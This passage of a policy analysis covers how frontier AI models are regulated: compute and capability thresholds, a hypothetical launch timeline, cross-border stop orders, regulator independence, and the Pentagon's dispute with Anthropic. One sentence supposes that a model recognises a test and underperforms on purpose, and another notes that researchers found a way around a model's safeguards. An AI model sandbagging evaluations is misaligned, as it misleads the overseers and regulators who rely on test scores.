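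The FRONTIER Act would make the problem hard to correct. It would require the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the threshold, but would only allow the Under Secretary to raise it. King wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower it as well.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because it trains its models more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That expected disadvantage makes the proposal more credible than the rules companies usually suggest for their competitors.

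McCandlish also blames the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. The threshold can be only part of the explanation, because SB 53 mostly covers incidents that cause actual harm, and lowering the threshold would not change that.

### For and against capability triggers

A test of what a model can do would catch an efficient or distilled model that a compute threshold misses. King suggests adding one to the FRONTIER Act, so that a model would also qualify if it scored high enough on any of several benchmarks that the Commerce Department would choose.

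Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan finds loss useful for research but objects to relying on it for limits, because it ignores everything later training adds. According to figures reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), but o3 scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on an index that combines many capability tests. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

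Kaplan also argues that capability scores are harder to manipulate than pretraining loss. Customers don't pay for a good pretraining loss, so a company could make it look worse and lose almost nothing. To make a trained model look less capable, the company would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors. The argument is weaker if the model recognises a test and underperforms, because its developer may then report a low score in good faith.

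The main weakness of a capability test is that it can't be run until the model exists, and someone then has to test every plausible candidate to find out which ones the law covers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role governments and companies expected them to play. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

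It is probably better to use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and then use the test results to decide which duties apply. The EU comes closest to this, because developers can rebut the presumption that applies above its threshold and the Commission can designate models below it. But designation helps only if the Commission learns of the model in time.

### A hypothetical launch in June 2027

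This example uses an invented US company that earned $5 billion last year. Over the past three years, it has earned more than $5 billion in total and spent $12 billion on AI development. It is training a hosted model with 6×10^25 operations, its largest so far, and the model turns out to be very good at hacking. We assume that the NSA's secret threshold covers the model. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. It plans to give the model to American partners on 3 May 2027 and to launch it in the US, the EU and the UK on 1 June. We apply the laws enacted by December 2026.

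- 4 January: The company settles its training plan, which shows that the model will pass 10^25 operations. It has until 18 January to notify the European Commission. It doesn't have to tell any American or British body.
- January to March: The AI Office can discuss the company's tests with it and ask for documents. Lawyers could dispute any stronger step before the model reaches the market.
- 3 April: The 30-day window before partner access opens. The company can let the US government test the model, but may decline. CAISI and UK AISI can test it in the same weeks, now that Washington has dropped its request that Britain wait.
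- 3 May: The American partners, whom the company has chosen with the government, receive the model. If they included a German bank, the model would probably count as being on the EU market from that day.
- 1 June: The public launch. The AI Office must have the company's model report by now, or an interim version with the rest to follow by about 22 June.
- After 1 June: The AI Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can request its withdrawal. If the company has broken the act, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of turnover, or $150 million.

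The Commerce Department could interrupt this schedule at any point with an export-control letter that takes effect at once. The White House could also ask for a limited launch, as it did with GPT-5.6. The Commission could forbid the European launch if it saw both an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence of a breach, while British officials could only try to persuade the developer.

California, New York and Illinois have almost no say over this release. The company earns ten times their revenue threshold, but it has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so it doesn't have to give them a safety framework, release report or incident report. Their attorneys general could still sue under general laws if the company deceived customers about the model's safety.

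Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in time, it would not fill the gap. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power and the clause ruling out other federal procedures apply only to models above the bill's compute threshold. This company's model is below it, so the Commerce Department could still send the company an export-control letter without offering the hearing the bill provides. A model above the threshold would have given the company these protections along with more duties.

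### The same launch at 2×10^26 operations

If the company uses 2×10^26 operations instead, it becomes a large frontier developer in all three states as soon as training begins. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with New York's office, and send California confidential summaries of the risks from using the model internally. Its release report is probably due on 3 May rather than 1 June, because SB 53 counts letting outsiders use a model as deployment, unless those outsiders are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit.

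None of these states can delay the launch without going to court. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that choice, calling compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, goes further, recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, though these recommendations are not law.

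Nothing changes in Europe, since both versions of the model exceed 10^25. But under the FRONTIER Act, the larger model would fall under the emergency power, and the company would need a licensed IVO because it exceeds both the $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending thresholds.

### Stop orders that cross borders

Suppose that on 4 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department bars foreigners from using the model. Customers in Lyon and Leeds would lose access, and neither the Commission nor the British government could make the company keep serving them. If the Commission withdrew the model from the EU market, Americans could still use it. The effects differ because the developer is based in the United States. The US government can threaten its executives and staff with prosecution, while the Commission controls access to one large market.

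*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how little influence allies had over the June order against Anthropic. European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at a G7 summit while Fable 5 was offline, but they did not take up the order there. RUSI expects such cut-offs to encourage countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. A British group that includes BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese open model. The order was meant to keep an American model away from China, but it could send customers to Chinese developers. RUSI doubts that most countries can become fully independent.

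The two governments could also give the company incompatible instructions. The Commission can demand a model's weights for an evaluation. American export-control law applies most clearly when a company hands over weights, and the deemed-export rule could apply even if European inspectors examined them in California. The company might then be fined if it refused access and prosecuted if it granted it. No such case is on the public record, but the June letter would have barred the AI Office's staff from using Fable 5, along with other foreigners.

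### Duplicate reports and secret findings

Suppose thieves copy the weights of the larger model, the one trained with 2×10^26 operations. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach like this to the AI Office. If nobody has been hurt, it probably doesn't have to report to the American states, because their definitions of a reportable incident require injury or worse. If the thieves then use the model in an attack that injures someone, the company must also report to New York and California, which have different deadlines.

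No single office sees every incident. This matters more than having to fill in several forms, which is a small burden for a company with $5 billion in revenue. The EU doesn't have to tell California about a theft of model weights that only EU rules require the company to report. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, once there is one. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal rule that covers stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, and would override the states' rules. But federal drafts have used different definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the definition in June's Great American AI Act broader than the states' in some respects and narrower in others.

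Under the White House order, the NSA might tell the company that its model is covered without explaining which capability put it over the threshold, so the engineers would not know which safeguard to strengthen. If the NSA did explain, the company could not lawfully include classified details in its report to the AI Office, even though the Commission can fine a developer for giving incomplete information. Britain might learn more through its long-standing intelligence partnership with the United States, but the EU as a body has no equivalent.

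RUSI contrasts the American review with the EU's powers to demand access, which rest on a published statute. A company can show a European judge the article under which the Commission acted, but it has never seen the American threshold and so can't show it to another government.

### The coordination that exists

The most practical coordination is among the testers. According to Open Philanthropy, governments agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to form a network of national AI safety institutes that would share information about capability evaluations. Its members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea, and they have run joint exercises to compare their methods. If two institutes get similar results from the same test, a developer may not need to repeat it for each of them. The network cannot approve or delay a release, and its members cannot use it to pass on the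 NSA's classified findings.

Six countries, including France and Canada, made a broader promise on 9 November 2026 when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts could help with the stolen weights, since a warning would not depend on whether each country's law defined the theft as an incident. But neither the United States nor China signed, so the government that took Fable 5 away from foreign users has not promised to warn them next time.

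On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reports. Such a framework could settle which government tests a model first and how much notice allies get before an order takes it offline. It would need support from Washington and Beijing to affect most frontier developers, but on 19 November President Trump had told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Even if governments met the deadline, they would finish almost six months after the hypothetical launch.

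## Whether these bodies can be independent of politicians and companies

The "independent oversight" that Guterres wants would need overseers who can refuse a president or a very rich company. Independence is hard to observe directly, but some of the things that protect it are easy to check: who appoints the head of the body and who can dismiss them, who controls the budget, whether the body publishes its reasons, whether a court can review its decisions, and whether its staff or funds come from the companies it judges.

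| Body | Leadership | Money | Reasons and court review | Ties to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department chooses, with no fixed term | $10 million a year through the department | Publishes little at present; makes no binding decisions | Needs developers' consent to test unreleased models |
| NSA-led review | President appoints and can dismiss the NSA's director | Congress, mostly in secret | Secret threshold and framework; no right to enforce the order | Developers helped design the framework |
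| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Must give reasons; EU Court of Justice | Relies on companies' reports but can demand access |
| UK AISI | Civil servants under a minister | Science department | Publishes research; makes no binding decisions | Needs developers' consent to test unreleased models |
| New York's AI office | Governor appoints the head of the parent department | Parent department charges the industries it supervises | Annual reports; state courts | Large developers must register |
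| Cyberspace Administration of China | Communist Party leadership | Chinese state | Lists approved services; courts are a weak check | Companies supply their own test results |

Politicians control either the leadership of each of the six bodies or the department above it. In April 2025 President Trump dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, without a public explanation. The NSA's director now decides which models the review covers, knowing that the president can dismiss them too.

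CAISI and UK AISI cannot block a model's release, so independence for them mostly means being able to publish unwelcome findings. UK AISI's staff have somewhat better protection, because the law requires the civil service to hire on merit and a new minister does not normally bring in a new director. But ministers decide what the institute works on. When they renamed it in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", they also said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

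The EU and New York do better on independence because companies can challenge their decisions in court. EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. New York's financial regulator, which houses the AI office, covers its costs through compulsory charges on the firms it supervises. A company cannot withhold these charges to punish a bad review, as it could with an assessor it chose and paid itself. New York's Attorney General, who brings the main lawsuits, is elected separately from the governor.

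A body can be free of company influence and still do whatever its political leaders want. China's internet regulator is also an office of the Communist Party, under a commission chaired by Xi Jinping, and was not designed to be independent of politicians. But it can be very tough on companies. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

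Congress used to protect American regulators from the president by putting several commissioners in charge and giving them long terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and by statute the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress could once have given an AI commission the same protection.

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court rejected a limit on the president's power to fire officials. It held that President Wilson could fire a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it ruled that President Roosevelt could not fire an FTC commissioner without a legal cause. The Court reasoned that the FTC worked partly like a legislature and partly like a court, so its members were not using the president's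 executive power.

Later judges found that description less and less convincing. In 2010 the Court struck down the removal protection for the board that Congress had created after Enron to inspect auditors. In 2020 it refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor* to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director.

President Trump fired the FTC's last two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He cited his administration's priorities, not neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and told an interviewer that it was vital for the Court to preserve the commission's independence (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The Supreme Court ruled against her six to three on 29 June 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the president must be able to remove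 at will the officers who exercise executive power for him.

The Court did not fully define that power. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the power includes writing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them inside the agency, and suing them on behalf of the United States. An AI commission that could forbid a release would do at least one of these things. Congress could still set seven-year terms by statute, but the president could probably dismiss every member on the first day.

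In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, kept their protection from being fired. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* notes that Chief Justice Roberts wrote both majority opinions. The Court relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the national banks of the early republic. An AI regulator has no comparable history. The dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

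### What Congress could still do

A body that only measures models and publishes the results might still qualify for protection, because the Court accepted that some federal offices carry no executive power. That reasoning would fit CAISI in its present voluntary form. It would fit the compulsory testing in OpenAI's blueprint less well, because a body that can force a developer to hand over a model is enforcing a law against a private party. No court has ruled on either arrangement.

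The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be in a weaker position. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who might therefore count as an "inferior officer", someone supervised by an official who answers directly to the president. *Slaughter* left the removal of inferior officers largely undecided. But the older exception for them covered only people with limited duties and no policymaking authority, and the Under Secretary would write rules and license the private assessors. A president could not simply fire the assessors, because they work for private firms, but the administration would control their licences.

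Congress could also use voting rules to make a commission harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority. Suppose an AI commission had five seats, no more than three for either party, and needed four votes to block a model. A president who wanted to punish a company would need at least one vote from the other party. Firing the two opposition members would leave three votes, too few to block a model. This works only if courts accept the party limit and the law requires four votes even when seats are empty.

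The same rule would let a president disable the commission by firing its members. That happened at the National Labor Relations Board, which lost its quorum when President Trump dismissed a member in January 2025. If an AI commission lost its quorum, it could no longer block a launch under a system that allowed models to launch unless the commission objected. Under a system that required approval for every launch, no new model could launch until the quorum was restored.

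A separate source of money would not make these bodies independent of politicians. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funding from the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget process, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director, whom the president had chosen, declined to request the next instalment.

Justice Gorsuch warned in his concurring opinion that Congress may need enough votes to override a veto if it wants to take power back from these agencies, because a president would not willingly give up control. The same would apply to any power over AI releases that Congress grants permanently. If the power had an expiry date, like the seven-year limit in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, the president would have to ask Congress for it again.

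### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

The best evidence of how political pressure on an AI company works is a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude was not safe for either.

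On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

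Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

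Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, suspended the president's directive, the contractor ban and one of the designations. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* sets out the underlying disagreement over whether the company or the Pentagon decides what Claude can safely do. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

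Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statute, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a sensitive system and does not authorise a general boycott. Anthropic lost only a broader claim about the separation of powers and some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

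The evidence of retaliation was unusually strong. The Pentagon had given Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a top-secret clearance. Its records showed no supply chain concern before the dispute. Its entire justification was a four-page memo, written after Hegseth's announcement, that complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after signing the memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

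The government's explanation also changed. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the Pentagon was running them, the government argued that a future version might arrive already sabotaged. Its lawyers said that AI models are so large and opaque that officials cannot inspect them as they would hardware. That is true, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

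The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was much more willing to trust the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, citing an active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The court found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that unpredictable models and distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The court also rejected Anthropic's First Amendment and due process claims (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

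So one designation is void and the other stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was also still open in October, in a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. When Lin issued her August judgment, Axios, in *Judge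 blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal that too.

### What the rulings mean for a release decision

Neither court decided whether the government may stop a model's release. The designations concerned what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy, and Anthropic could keep selling Claude to everyone else. Lin's reasoning would apply to a release order if officials used one to punish a company for its opinions. It might matter more there, because Congress has barred most ordinary court review of export-control orders but companies can still bring constitutional claims.

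Such a claim would be harder to prove. The government can defeat a retaliation claim by showing that it would have acted anyway, and for its June decision, it could point to the method Amazon's researchers had found for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The public record of that decision contains nothing like Hegseth's announcement, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". Officials who have read Lin's ruling will also know to avoid putting evidence of retaliation in writing.

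The due process finding has a similar limit. Lin held that the Pentagon had shown no urgency that justified acting before hearing from Anthropic. Officials could more easily show such urgency if a model already in public use could immediately help hackers.

Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, sees the designation and the export controls as two versions of the same threat, because an administration needs only one available legal tool to retaliate. The Center for American Progress fears a quieter abuse, in which a president holds back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which his family has invested. A lawsuit would do little to help the first company if it never learned why its model was delayed.

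### American pressure on European enforcement

The European Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade with Washington. Its commissioners therefore have to consider, as an independent agency would not, whether fining an American developer might lead to European carmakers losing access to the US market.

The United States has openly objected to European AI rules. Vice President Vance said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December his trade office named European companies that might face retaliation, including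 SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped write the EU's digital laws.

Most of these threats concerned taxes, competition and online content, as did the reaction to Google's fine in July 2026. Any effect on the AI Act is harder to show. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a delay. The EU left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. If the Commission finds a serious breach and settles for a promise, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it did so because of the evidence or the trade dispute.

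### How companies influence the people who judge them

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It need not involve bribery. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how companies might achieve it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, and nine mentioned control over information.

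Developers' control over information is a particular problem for CAISI and UK AISI. If either body publishes a damaging report, the developer could withhold its next model without giving a reason. Staff may therefore soften a finding even if nobody asks them to. The EU AI Office is less exposed to this pressure because it can demand access.

People also move between government and AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of UK AISI, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. These moves don't prove that anyone favoured a company, and testers who had never worked on a frontier model would miss a great deal. The risk of bias is greatest when officials expect their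 next job to be at a company they are judging. Collin Burns's four days at CAISI suggest that having worked at a company can also be a political liability.

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 figure. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year in 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, ten times CAISI's yearly budget. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

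AI companies don't all want the same thing from regulation. Anthropic, for example, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports it. These differences make it less likely that the whole industry will capture a regulator, but one company could still try to use the regulator against another. Officials should be especially wary when a developer reports a fault in a rival's model, as Amazon reportedly did before the June order, though Amazon also invests in Anthropic and had reasons to protect it.

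### The case for political control

Many people would reject independence for decisions about national security. If a new model helps a foreign army break into power stations, voters can punish a president who allowed its release, but they can't vote out a commissioner with a seven-year term. The Supreme Court argues this more generally in *Slaughter*, quoting Alexander Hamilton's warning that shared executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". It adds that agencies free of the president often end up more obedient to Congress. Elected leaders also have to weigh a model's danger against alliances, trade and military needs, which a technical body has no mandate to do.

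This is a good argument for letting a president or minister make the final decision in an emergency, but not for secrecy, because voters can blame the right person only if they know who decided what. In 2026 the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models while one of its offices handled the lists of customers for early access. Elections are also a slow remedy, since a frontier model may be out of date within a year. And a US president in a second term cannot run for re-election.

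Several compromises would keep the decision with elected leaders but make it harder to abuse. Fixed terms are now the weakest of these in the United States. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but President Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. A fixed term still makes a dismissal more conspicuous. *Slaughter* does not apply to state governments, so New York could protect the head of its AI office from dismissal if its legislature and constitution allowed it.

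Published reasons offer more protection. Lin could compare the Pentagon's explanations with its emails because the lawsuit forced the Pentagon to produce a record. If officials had to publish their reasons with every order restricting a model, and give classified details only to a judge, they would commit to one explanation at the start. They could still write a dishonest explanation, but it would be harder to replace later.

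Time limits require the government to act again if it wants a restriction to continue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could renew a 90-day order only with new findings. But a short order can end before a court reviews it. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and Lin issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic filed its lawsuit, which was fast for a case of that size. For review to come in time, a law would have to require a hearing within days.

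A fast hearing protects a company only if the judge is willing to question the government. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse Anthropic's emergency request, and it ruled against the company 200 days after the case began. Companies would appeal directly to that court under the AI Kill Switch Act, and after first going to district court under the FRONTIER Act. If the September ruling survives, an administration that cites national security could expect considerable deference from the D.C. Circuit. Congress could reduce that deference by specifying in the statute what evidence the government must produce and by placing the burden of proof on the government.
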